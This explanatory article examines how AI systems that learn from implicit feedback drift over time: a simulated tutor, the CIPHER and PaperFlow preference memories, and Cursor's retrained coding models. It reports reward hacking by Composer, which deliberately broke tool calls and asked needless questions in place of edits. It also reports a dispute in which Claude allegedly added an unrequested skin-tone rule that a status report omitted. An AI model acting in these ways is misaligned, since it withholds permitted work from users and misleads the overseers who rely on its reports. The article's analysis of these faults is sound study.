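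The error can be much larger when examples substitute for each other. Suppose a forecasting model copies the price of the most similar past evening, and its data includes two almost identical ones at €100. Removing either one makes no difference, as with the six trolley trips of which five would have been enough, so even exact retraining would give both an influence of zero. Removing both might lower the forecast to €75. An operator who suspects a faulty week therefore has to test removing the whole week, because a list of the most influential single evenings might not include any from that week.

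The order of the data also matters, but the formula leaves it out because it describes a model fitted to all its data at once. A forecaster on a stream learns from one observation at a time. Suppose its forecast moves a tenth of the way towards each new price. After a long run of €75 evenings, one evening at €100 raises the forecast by €2.50. After twenty more evenings at €75, only about €0.30 of that increase remains, so the same observation has much less influence if it came earlier. In more complex models, early observations can also change how the model learns from later ones. For example, once a decision tree has split on wind speed, it sorts every later evening by that split.

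To take the order into account, engineers can save *checkpoints*, copies of the model at successive points in its training, and trace an example's effect from one to the next, though this requires storage and planning. Muschalik and colleagues note that models on a stream typically discard each observation once they have learned from it. If the company hasn't kept the data separately, nobody can calculate which evenings were responsible. Influence functions in this form also need a model whose parameters can change smoothly, so they don't work for the tree-based models in many stream experiments.

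Suppose that the real reason for the higher forecasts is the closure of a gas-fired power station that used to supply calm evenings. With all the data in storage, the operator could get these answers:

| Method | Possible answer | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental feature importance | The model relies more on wind speed than it did in February. | Whether calm weather now raises or lowers the forecast |
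| Comparison with a reference version | Forecasts have changed by €4 on average and by €13 on calm evenings. | Whether the market changed or the model is wrong |
| Classifier for old and new data | Calm evenings at about €88 are new; those at €75 have disappeared. | Why prices rose |
| Influence of past data | Without the calm evenings in March, the forecast would still be close to €75. | Whether those prices will last |

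The power station appears in none of the answers because no input recorded it, so the operator has to supply that information. But it is much easier to ask a colleague in the energy market what happened to prices on calm evenings in March than to ask why the forecasts look odd.

### When the system produces its own evidence

The company is too small to affect the price of electricity, so its forecaster learns from data it did not influence. Systems that respond to people are different because their decisions affect what people do next. Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, simulated an AI tutor caught in a feedback loop, learning from evidence that its own decisions helped produce.

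The tutor estimates each student's ability on a scale from 0 to 1 and sets exercises of matching difficulty. A language model marks the written answers, and the tutor updates its estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (result − expected chance of success)

The result is 1 for an answer marked right and 0 for one marked wrong. Because the exercises match the estimate, the tutor's predicted success rate is always about one half. Each answer therefore moves the estimate by about 0.1.

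Suppose a student understands the subject but writes in a second language, and the grader sometimes mistakes clumsy English for a wrong answer. If the student's ability is 0.6 and the grader marks a correct answer wrong, the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.5 instead of rising to 0.7. The next exercise is then easier and teaches less, because students in the simulation learn most from exercises that match their ability.

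The tutor cannot detect this. Leaving chance aside, its estimate settles where half the answers are marked right. If the grader rejects 5% of correct answers, the student has to get 52.6% right to reach that rate, which under the simulation's formula happens when the exercises are about 0.15 below the student's real ability. The tutor then predicts a success rate of one half and records the same rate, so a drift detector that monitors prediction errors would report nothing.

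Kamalov and colleagues ran this for 10,000 artificial students over 100 steps and repeated the run 50 times. The grader misjudged a fifth of the students and marked the rest correctly. Both groups started with the same range of abilities.

| | Correct marking | 5% of right answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average ability at the end | 0.922 | 0.884 |
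| Tutor's estimate at the end | 0.682 | 0.593 |

The tutor's estimate in the last column is 0.29 too low, but it is also 0.24 too low for students whose answers the tutor graded correctly, because this simple tutor's estimates lag behind students' improvement. Misgrading therefore accounts for roughly 0.05 of the error. The loss of ability is smaller, at 0.038, but it grows quickly with the error rate, to 0.089 at 10% and 0.206 at 20%.

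The size of the harm also depends on the tutor. When a neural network replaced the simple formula, the tutor still underestimated the misjudged students and gave them easier exercises, but at 5% misgrading they ended up as able as the others. A gap in ability appeared only at about 15% misgrading, so the underestimate is a more robust finding than the ability gap.

The 5% comes from a small measurement. Kamalov and colleagues wrote 40 correct answers in standard American English, rewrote them with typical second-language errors and gave both versions to three language models. One model rejected two of the rewritten answers, the other two rejected none, and the difference was not statistically significant. The simulation shows what such a bias would cause, but the measurement only makes it plausible that some graders have it.

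A student's answer isn't quite implicit feedback as defined here, because the tutor uses it to infer ability rather than preference. Still, the student means it as an answer, not as a request for easier work. The same loop could arise in a system that learns preferences. If a music service wrongly infers that someone dislikes jazz, it will stop playing jazz and then collect no evidence that the person enjoys it.

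Suppose a teacher asks why a student's exercises have become so easy. The log would show a series of answers marked wrong, followed by a lower estimate of the student's ability. Importance scores would show that the tutoring system relies on recent marks, but it always did. A classifier trained on old and new data would show that the student now works on easier exercises, but the system itself caused that difference. Removing one misgraded answer from the stored data would correct the estimate for that step but leave all the later exercises in the data, including those the system would never have set without the mistake.

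The teacher needs to see the student's original answer next to the mark, because a record of only "right" or "wrong" doesn't preserve the evidence of the error. Kamalov and colleagues suggest that software for teachers should flag cases where a student's history conflicts with the system's predictions, but they haven't tested this with teachers.

They simulated a remedy in which the tutor regularly checks its low estimates. If a student has stayed well below the group's level for five steps in a row, the tutor sets an exercise slightly harder than its estimate suggests. If the student passes, the estimate rises to that level. At 5% misgrading, this reduced the gap in ability from 0.038 to 0.003. The correctly marked students also benefited, finishing at 0.975 instead of 0.922, so the checks evidently correct the tutor's general slowness as well as the effect of misgrading.

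Setting exercises of random difficulty about a tenth of the time hardly helped, leaving a gap of 0.035. The targeted checks work better partly because the tutor keeps the result of a success. However, the artificial students failed nearly half of these checks, which real students might find discouraging. The same faulty grader also marks the checks. At 20% misgrading, a gap of 0.043 remained, and reducing it further would require a more accurate grader.

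## Writing assistants that put inferred preferences into words

Some writing assistants store what they infer about a user as a phrase, such as "short emails, no closing". A tutoring program that underestimates a student stores that estimate as a number instead, and a teacher can't tell from the number what it is based on. The writing assistants run on a language model, and the software adds the phrase to the model's instructions the next time the model writes something similar. This doesn't change the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

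*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework for writing assistants that put inferred preferences into words, and CIPHER, a method that learns from the edits people make to a draft before using it. These edits are implicit feedback, because someone who shortens an email wants a shorter email and isn't trying to teach the assistant. The researchers left the model's weights unchanged because training a separate model for each of millions of users would be expensive and could invalidate the safety tests that the original model had passed.

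### One edit from start to finish

In one of the paper's examples, the assistant summarises an encyclopedia article about Puerto Plata, a province of the Dominican Republic, in several paragraphs. The user turns them into a list, with separate entries for the location, capital, founding and so on.

CIPHER first measures how much the user changed the draft. It uses edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text, where tokens are words or parts of words. If each word is one token, changing "Dear Professor Lee" to "Hi Lee" gives an edit distance of 2, because it replaces one word and deletes another.

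If the amount of editing exceeds a set tolerance, CIPHER gives the language model both versions and prompts it to write a short phrase describing the user's general preferences in style and formatting. For the Puerto Plata summary, a good phrase would be "brief, with bullet points". CIPHER stores the phrase with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the article's content so that software can compare it with other articles.

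Suppose the user later wants a summary of an article about another province. CIPHER turns this article into a vector too, finds the most similar articles in its memory and retrieves their phrases. It can use only the closest match, or take the five closest and have the language model condense their phrases into one. It then prompts the model to write a summary for a user who prefers that style. If this works, the new summary is a list from the start.

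When the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores another copy of the phrase it just used, paired with the new article. It doesn't ask the model for a new phrase, because the model would wrongly answer that the user has no preference. Like the Nest, CIPHER treats a lack of correction as approval.

As a result, after ten unedited drafts, the memory may contain eleven entries that all go back to the Puerto Plata edit. An unedited draft is weaker evidence than an edit that the phrase suits the user, but the memory doesn't distinguish between them. The step that condenses five phrases into one favours whatever occurs most often, so the repeated entries give the original inference extra weight. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a similar process in conversations, where a system's earlier inferences stay in the context and influence later ones until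 the user's latest message has less effect. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Tests with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes. GPT-4, then a leading language model, played both the assistant and the user. The simulated user had a different preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a question-and-answer style for film reviews. The researchers did not tell the assistant which kind of document it had. Each run covered 200 documents, and they measured the total amount of editing the user did.

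| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Assistant given the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the amount of editing needed by about a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. On summaries, an assistant that learned a single preference for all documents did worse than one that learned nothing, probably because it applied a style that suited one kind of document to all the others. A user of such an assistant might find a film review rewritten as a children's story and not know that their edits to news articles caused this.

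These results date from 2024, and the models have improved greatly since. GPT-4 both made the edits and interpreted them, which made the task easier in one respect, because people edit less consistently and for more reasons.

The few participants did not use the assistant for their own writing. Seven acquaintances of the researchers compared 15 pairs of summaries, each with one from CIPHER and one from a method that shows the model past edits directly. They preferred CIPHER's summary in 73.3% of the pairs. In another test, three people edited summaries to match a preference the researchers had given them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written using the preference itself.

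### What an operator can do with a stored phrase

The person responsible for a writing assistant is usually its user, who may notice that it now writes summaries as lists. With CIPHER, the user can read the five phrases behind the latest summary instead of having to estimate the influence of past data. Gao and colleagues point out that people could also correct a stored preference, although nobody did so in their experiments.

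A phrase such as "Brief, with bullet points" describes what the assistant is trying to do but not why. "You turned a summary into a list on 3 March" would be more useful, because the user could check it against their own memory. CIPHER stores only the phrase and the vector, so a designer would have to add the date, the draft and the edit before it could give this explanation. *Proactive Service Agents* recommends that an assistant's memory include where each entry came from, its confidence level, how long to keep it and who may delete it.

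Deleting an entry is easy but may not have the desired effect. If four of the five retrieved phrases mention bullet points, removing one will probably change nothing, just as removing one of the hospital robot's six trolley trips would have left it on the same route. Copies of the phrase saved from unedited drafts would also remain. Correcting a single entry may also fail, because CIPHER treats all five phrases alike and the other four can outweigh it. A user who wants paragraphs again needs a way to find every entry that traces back to the same edit, or to mark the correction as an instruction that overrides those entries.

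A dispute in November 2026 shows why it also matters who wrote a stored rule, although an AI agent reportedly made this rule for itself rather than inferring it from implicit feedback. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Anthropic's model Claude of altering the company's code so that it ignored members' stated preferences about skin tone. According to his timeline, a helper agent extended an existing restriction to skin tone, and a shortened status report for the company's leaders later left skin tone out. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) also reports his claim that a different agent picked up the rule on a new task a month later. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is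 Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) quotes the reply from Edwin Arbus of Anthropic that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He said some of the reports resembled "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it set itself during long tasks, and that users can ask it to review and remove them. One of the people Kozloski invited to check the logs objected that Claude had told an engineer about the change. Keeper's engineer compiled the timeline, a Google model summarised it, and Kozloski published redacted exhibits. The news reports mention no independent check of the complete logs, and Kozloski had not released the logs behind a further accusation, that Claude sabotaged a model for estimating IQ.

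### Whether the phrase is right, and whether the model follows it

An assistant can describe a preference in a readable phrase and still have misinterpreted the user's edits. This was the most common kind of failure Gao and colleagues found when they examined CIPHER's failures on summaries, though the phrases were usually incomplete rather than false. For Reddit posts, the simulated user wanted short, emotional texts that addressed the reader as "you", but in round 14 the assistant had learned only "Concise and coherent storytelling". A user who checked this entry would find nothing to object to, even though it omits the most noticeable part of the preference.

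CIPHER's prompt to the model can also cause errors, because it covers only style and formatting and has no category for edits made for other reasons. If a user deletes a colleague's name from three emails because the colleague has left the company, the model might conclude that the user prefers an impersonal tone. CIPHER has no filter comparable to the classifier for Porsche's driving assistant, which was meant to discard such cases before the car learned from them.

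The researchers also measured how often the phrases were right. They counted a phrase as correct if its wording was closer to the true preference for that kind of document than to the preference for any other kind. The four versions of CIPHER scored between 48% and 57% on summaries, where guessing would score 20%, and between 36% and 49% on emails, where guessing would score 25%.

In both tasks, the version with the most accurate phrases needed the most editing of the four. The differences could be due to chance, since each version had only three runs. But the results do not support the idea that an assistant whose drafts need little editing must have understood its user.

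The email results give another reason for doubt. CIPHER is supposed to retrieve preferences from similar documents, but only about a quarter of the entries it retrieved came from the same kind of email, which is what random selection would achieve. Edits still fell sharply, possibly because phrases such as "short" or "professional" suit several kinds of email. A user who opened the memory to see why a message to a friend had turned out well might then find a preference learned from reports to a superior.

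A correct description of a preference doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the true preference, the amount of editing fell to 14% of the level without learning for summaries and to 6% for emails. The three human editors changed nearly a quarter of the summaries written this way. Some of these edits may reflect the editors' inconsistency, but others presumably corrected drafts that didn't follow the preference.

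A user can test whether a stored phrase affects a draft by requesting the same draft with and without it. Because the model's weights stay the same, any consistent difference comes from the phrase. If drafts vary between attempts, the user needs several of each kind. The test is much harder for a system such as Cursor's coding models, which learn by changing their weights, because there is no phrase to remove. Even with CIPHER, the test shows only whether the phrase affects the draft, not whether the user ever had the preference it describes.

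### A profile with defined effects

More recent work gives the memory a fixed structure. *PaperFlow* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends new scientific papers every day. It isn't a writing assistant, but it also learns from implicit feedback and stores what it learns in a profile that people can read and edit. The profile has separate fields for research topics, favoured authors and institutions, preferred kinds of paper, and the style of the reports the system writes about papers the user selects.

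The fields keep different kinds of feedback separate. Selecting a paper or reading it at length is treated as strong evidence of interest in its topic, while skipping a paper is only weak evidence against it. A complaint that a report is too long changes only the field for report style. CIPHER doesn't separate feedback this way, and a single phrase may combine several inferences from one edit.

PaperFlow also limits how much a topic's weight can change in one day:

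|new weight − old weight| ≤ ε

If ε were 0.05, a topic would need at least eight days to rise from 0.10 to 0.50, so one afternoon of reading about an unfamiliar subject can't transform the next day's list. The system labels a possible change of interest "Observing" while the evidence is insufficient, and "Shifting" once the change has lasted long enough. For the hospital robot, the equivalent of "Observing" would have been a warning on Wednesday, before the route changed. Users could correct a misunderstanding at the "Observing" stage, although Wang and colleagues didn't test whether such labels help anyone do so.

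The profile affects the ranking through a sum of separate scores, including one for matching topics and one for authors and paper quality. A user can therefore roughly predict the effect of removing an author from the profile, but not the effect of inserting a phrase into a language model's instructions. The overall recommendation score stayed between 54.8 and 56.3 out of 100 across the 14 language models tried in the system.

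The evaluation covered 24 simulated researchers over 50 days. About 415 new papers appeared each day, and each method could recommend 20 of them. One measure comes close to testing whether the stored profile predicts behaviour, because it compares the ranking with the papers the simulated researchers chose to read. All scores are out of 100.

| | PaperFlow | Scholar Inbox, the strongest rival overall |
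|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the users' choices | 70.88 | 33.47 |
| Agreement with hidden relevance labels | 50.65 | 39.00 |
| Blind rating by people | 65.56 | 55.56 |

The gap in the top row is probably too large. The simulated users chose from 24,000 displayed papers, which is exactly one list of 20 for each user and day. Six methods were compared, so at least five must have been judged on choices from lists they hadn't produced. If the lists were PaperFlow's own, as the description of the benchmark suggests, the other methods lost points for recommending good papers that the users never saw. The other two rows don't depend on these choices, and show a smaller advantage for PaperFlow.

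### A new memory is not a new policy

*Proactive Service Agents* warns against confusing the contents of a memory with the way a system makes decisions. Suppose an assistant offers to rewrite a paragraph during a video call, the user dismisses the offer, and the software stores "rejected help during a call". The *policy*, the rule that determines when the assistant interrupts, may be unchanged. According to the survey, several recent systems update their memory or retrieve past experience but don't make controlled changes to this policy.

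The new entry shows only that the software recorded the event, not that its behaviour has changed. A user who finds it might reasonably expect no more interruptions during calls, and would be puzzled by the next one. The survey recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases for each version of an adaptive system. These would also reveal changes that no memory entry explains, such as those after the provider replaces the language model.

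The survey also separates preferences from permission and keeps them in different records. Software may infer from twenty accepted drafts that a user likes its emails, but it still needs permission to send them. That permission has to come from an act the system can verify, such as the user agreeing to a request. An operator who asks why an assistant sent a message should therefore be able to find the user's consent in the permission record.

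### What a silent assistant cannot learn

An assistant that offers help unprompted learns from acceptances and rejections, but it gets neither when it doesn't offer help. Suppose a writer pauses 100 times in a week and would welcome help in 30 of those pauses. The table compares two hypothetical versions of an assistant, one of which interrupts only when it is highly confident.

| | Speaks in 20 pauses | Speaks in 10 pauses |
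|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted | 15 | 9 |
| Offers rejected | 5 | 1 |
| Acceptance rate | 75% | 90% |
| Pauses in which the writer wanted help but got none | 15 | 21 |

The more cautious version looks better in the log, where only the first three rows would appear, but it helps the writer less often. *Proactive Service Agents* concludes that a system rewarded for acceptance will favour moments when people readily accept and may overlook other people who would have benefited.

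The assistant can estimate the missing row by occasionally making an offer when it would normally stay silent. If the version on the left made an offer in a random tenth of its 80 silent pauses, the writer would accept one or two of those eight offers on average. Each acceptance would represent about ten similar pauses, which suggests 10 to 20 missed opportunities. This calculation requires the software to record the probability of each offer, and the estimate remains rough until the software has made many more offers. The writer would also reject six or seven of the eight offers as interruptions. The survey limits such experiments to cases where ethics and safety allow them.

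An assistant's memory can mislead operators even when every entry is accurate. If the assistant stopped offering help with opening paragraphs after two rejections in January, the entry "rejected help with openings" may still be there in June, since the writer has had no later offers to accept. An operator who reads the entry should also see how many times the assistant has offered this help since January.

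## Cursor's coding models, retrained on users' reactions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses its customers' reactions to change its language models' weights several times a day, whereas a writing assistant that stores its inferences as phrases leaves the weights unchanged. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the editor Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The operators here are software developers, who review the code the models write and are responsible for what it does. They learn about the training from the company's blog posts, and the evidence of what they noticed comes mainly from complaints on its forum.

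### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor Tab predicts a developer's next edit. Each time the developer types a character or moves the cursor, the model may display a suggestion, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Someone who presses it wants the code and isn't trying to train the model. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (reinforcement learning), reports more than 400 million requests a day. Dong (2024), in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, had already described training on such behaviour at another company, Augment, whose completion model learned from the company's staff and from volunteers.

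The training converts each reaction into a *reward signal*, a number that tells the model how good its output was. Jain's example assumes that Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

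0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward for showing it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | Show nothing |
| 25% | 0 | Either |
| 40% | 0.15 | Show it |

The example is correct, and the threshold depends only on the two rewards. If they were 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%, and the model would learn to withhold many more suggestions even if users behaved the same way. Cursor's real reward is more complicated because it also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

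Jain contrasts this with a separate filter that a programmer found in GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features and blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. An engineer could explain a missing suggestion by looking up its score. Tab has no such score, because its threshold exists only as a tendency in the model's weights.

The method needs users' reactions to the current model, because an older model's suggestions might not be ones the current model would make. Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint of the model to its users before the next round of training. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

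Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. If both percentages are relative, the new model would make 790 and users would accept about 303, so dismissals would fall from 700 to about 487. A developer might still mistake Tab's drop in suggestions for a fault.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source team's attempt to reproduce Cursor's method. The team modified an editor plug-in to report a rejection if the user didn't press Tab within ten seconds. But it had too few users, so a language model graded the suggestions instead. A small model's average grade rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but this is little evidence of how well a model learns from real reactions.

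### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's own model for larger tasks. It works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code across a project while the developer supervises. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains the model from live use.

Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens of this activity, turns the responses into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for significant regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, which allows four or five versions a day.

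Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then behaves differently.

The company tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the retrained model and comparing their reactions with those of other users:

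| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give neither the number of users nor a margin of error. The changes are also too small for any one developer to notice. If 10% of replies used to draw a dissatisfied follow-up and the change is relative, the rate is now 9.69%, or one fewer dissatisfied follow-up in about 320 replies.

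Jackson and colleagues don't publish the reward formula. If it uses the same user reactions as the test, the results show that training worked as intended, but not that those reactions are a good measure of quality. For example, an edit can persist because it is good or because nobody has looked at it yet. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem with acceptance rates. GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible rate in Copilot, which can favour many short, simple suggestions, so it now also measures how much of the accepted code developers keep.

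### Broken tool calls on hard tasks

An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. If a request is malformed, nothing runs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data, so a broken call could never receive a negative reward.

Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure −1, and Composer succeeds at some type of task 20% of the time. The average reward for a real attempt is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call doesn't change the weights, which here amounts to a reward of 0. Each round of training makes real attempts at such tasks less likely, so broken calls become more likely in their place. On easy tasks, where Composer succeeds 80% of the time, a real attempt gets 0.6 on average, and the model keeps making valid calls.

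Users would have seen more failed calls, mostly on difficult work. They could easily have blamed the tool, the connection or the task. A log would have shown that the request was malformed, but not why this now happened more often. Jackson and colleagues don't report how the company noticed the problem, how long it lasted or how many people it affected.

Cursor says Composer "figured out" that it could avoid a negative reward by deliberately breaking a call. The reward arithmetic could produce the same behaviour without any such plan, and Cursor presents no evidence of one beyond the behaviour itself. The difference matters to a developer deciding how far to trust the model. If the training data left out these failures, engineers can fix that, but a developer told that the model cheats on hard tasks might expect it to cheat elsewhere.

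Cursor fixed the fault by including broken calls as negative examples. In the invented case, a broken call now earns −1, so even an attempt that usually fails is a better choice than a broken call.

The methods for tracing a behaviour change to past data would have had trouble with this case, because the fault was in the rule that selected the data. Cursor had thrown the broken calls away, so an influence calculation could only have identified the failed attempts that remained, which users had good reason to reject.

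### More questions and fewer edits

The second unwanted change was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward comes from the edits it makes, so a bad edit can lower the reward. Composer could avoid that risk by asking a clarifying question, which left no code to judge. It began to do this in cases where it would previously have made a risky edit.

This would have looked to a user like an assistant becoming more careful. Any one of the questions might have been reasonable, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward had no point at which asking became worse than editing, so nothing stopped the trend. Cursor monitors the percentage of responses in which Composer edits code, which Jackson and colleagues say falls steeply if nobody intervenes. The company changed the reward function to stabilise this rate, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula, so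 outsiders can't check whether it now discourages useful questions.

Tab learned to do less in much the same way as Composer. Tab received a reward of 0 when it showed nothing, and Composer avoided a penalty when it asked a question. Cursor considers the drop in Tab's suggestions an improvement but the drop in Composer's edits a fault. That difference comes from what the company wanted, which can't be determined from the usage data.

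Both of Composer's unwanted changes are examples of *reward hacking*, behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the designers intended. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to sustain, since real users object when a model doesn't do its job. Those objections help only if the reward reflects them. In both cases the model drifted towards behaviour that the reward didn't count, and people at Cursor had to find the omission.

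### Why the symptom doesn't reveal the cause

Other coding models have become too cautious for different reasons. GitHub first trained its *next edit suggestions*, a feature similar to Tab, on pull requests (sets of changes that developers submit for review). These contain finished code, and the resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code.

Alibaba Cloud's *The Next Evolution Toward Intelligent Editing* describes another cause in Qoder NEXT, a model that learns from whether users accept, change, reject or ignore its suggestions. Suppose a developer wants to update a record, save it and print a message, but the model suggests updating the record, deleting it and printing the message. Ordinary training penalises the whole sequence, including the correct first step, so the model learns to suggest less overall.

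| Model | Source of the excessive caution | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | The reward didn't penalise edits it failed to make | A new reward function |
| GitHub's first attempt | The training data showed only finished code | Recordings of volunteers at work |
| Early versions of Qoder NEXT | One wrong step counted against the whole sequence | A penalty only for the first wrong step |

A developer who finds a model hesitant can't tell these apart, and apparently some of the people who answer questions about it can't either. In *Has Composer been nerfed already?*, a forum thread from November 2025, a user reported that Composer had started handing back work it used to do itself and that its tool calls were failing more often. The reply was "Nothing has changed!", with advice to start a new conversation. The user later found the model better for a few hours and then worse again.

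These symptoms resemble the two changes that the company disclosed four months later, but nobody has shown that live training caused the symptoms. The ups and downs might equally be due to server load, different tasks or chance.

Around August 2026, Dan_B complained in the thread *Total non-starter* that Cursor was asking questions in every new chat. Another post quotes a question that offered "continue finishing" as both option a and option b. The reply called this known model behaviour and suggested writing a rule against questions or selecting a specific model, but gave no cause. Dan_B was using Auto, a mode that picks a model for each request, and one participant found that Composer 2.5 didn't have the problem, so the episode is weak evidence that the March fault had returned.

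Users also disagree about how many questions Composer should ask. In *Wish Cursor would ask more questions back*, ForumDragon describes watching it spend several minutes on four possible sources of a bug, three of which were impossible, and would have preferred a question first. When everyone shares one set of weights, training that pleases Dan_B may make the model worse for ForumDragon, who would see a change in behaviour caused entirely by other users' reactions.

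### What a team could find out for itself

Suppose a team gives its agent 20 tasks a day, and the agent asks an unnecessary question in 10% of them. If the rate doubles, the daily count rises from two to four, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling with an ordinary statistical test, the team would need about 200 tasks from before the change and 200 from after it, or ten days of each. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours can release 48 in ten days. The team would be comparing averages over dozens of models, and the fault might be gone before the comparison was complete. Cursor can detect the same change much sooner because it can count across all its users.

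The team can't trace the change to its own behaviour either. Each update uses billions of tokens, and if a typical conversation takes up 100,000, every billion represents 10,000 conversations. The team would contribute about four conversations to each five-hour round. A family with a Nest can remember turning the dial, but these developers would need to see other people's reactions, which may include confidential code.

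An explanation based on individual signals would be of little use to them anyway. The model's developer could explain the change without exposing anyone's data by saying that Composer asks more questions because its reward didn't count the edits it failed to make. Only the developer can give this explanation, because only the developer knows the reward.

### What users learn about versions

Cursor announces named releases. Its announcement *Composer 2.5 is now live!* described the new model as better at long tasks, more reliable at following complex instructions and more pleasant to work with, and said users could still choose Composer 2. These descriptions are general, but a developer who notices a difference that day at least knows that the model is new.

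These announcements include no such notice for the frequent checkpoints. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* still says the company ships an improved checkpoint several times a day, so one name may cover a long series of models. Jackson and colleagues write that the new versions go out "behind Auto" but don't say whether people who select Composer by name get the same ones.

Auto mode is another possible cause of changed behaviour, because it may send a request to Composer, Claude, Gemini or another model, depending on the task and the current load, according to a reply in *Is auto the same as composer?*. In *Show which model handled each step when using Auto mode*, Jose_E_Carrillo asked for a label on every answer, partly to investigate answers that seem worse than yesterday's. A reply confirmed that users had no way to see the exact model, but another user then found model names in a database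 that the editor keeps on the user's computer. Asking the agent doesn't help, since a developer in *I'm trying to figure out what model was used* quotes it as saying that it is Auto and can't read out which model is behind it.

| What may have changed | What a user could find out in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Composer's weights | The name of the release, but not the checkpoint |
| Auto's choice of model | The model's name, in a local database |
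| The models available to Auto | No public list |
| The editor | Its version number and date |

In *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, a user suspected that Auto had stopped sending difficult tasks to Claude Opus. Those who replied neither confirmed nor denied this, since Cursor doesn't publish its routing thresholds. They asked for request identifiers so that the team could look up the individual requests, but noted that these may be unavailable in Privacy Mode. As an alternative, they recommended picking a model by name. That removes Auto's choice as a possible cause, though Composer's checkpoint might still change.

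GitHub tells its users more. According to GitHub, people who let Copilot Chat choose a model can hover over any response to see which one produced it. For its next edit suggestions, GitHub published how each of the first year's three major updates compared with the version then in use:

| Change in | April | May | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a suggestion appeared | +17.9% | −18.8% | −24.5% |
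| How often developers accepted one | +10.0% | +23.2% | +26.5% |
| How often developers hid one | −17.5% | −20.0% | −25.6% |

A developer who saw fewer suggestions in May could learn from this that the change was real and intended. GitHub also says it made the change because users had complained of too many suggestions.

Explaining changes is easier for GitHub because it changes its model rarely and deliberately. It trains on recorded editing sessions and on grades from a large language model, and uses live reactions mainly to decide whether a finished candidate is good enough. It tested nearly thirty candidate models over one summer and released none. It is exploring a version that adapts to each developer, which would need a different kind of notice.

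Cursor already tracks how often Composer edits code. It could publish that rate and write a notice only when the rate changes by more than a set amount, since nobody would read four or five notices a day. That amount would be one of the thresholds Ferrario and Hatherley call for. A team that saw the published rate falling would know the problem wasn't in its own project, even before Cursor found the cause.

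### Training data that keeps the reason

A reward of −0.25 records that a user rejected a suggestion but not what was wrong with it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent Cloud that learns from the code users write instead. When the model makes a suggestion, the software stores the text before and after the cursor. It waits until the developer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, then treats whatever is between the two stored passages as the right answer. A second language model trims this answer to the length of a useful suggestion.

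The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, by the company's own measurement. If Echo's model began to recommend a different function, engineers could look for cases where users had replaced the old function with the new one and show the pattern without revealing anyone's project. Echo's weak point is its assumption that code is correct once its author has moved on, since a developer may open another file just to look something up. Dong and colleagues use further automatic checks to remove bad examples, but those checks also rely on a language model.

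Alibaba Cloud releases a retrained version of Qoder NEXT every 24 hours and claims 65% higher acceptance rates. It also uses users' corrections, such as changing "getName" to "getDisplayName". However, it groups suggestions that users ignored with those they dismissed with the Escape key, so an explanation based on its records could misreport inattention as disagreement.

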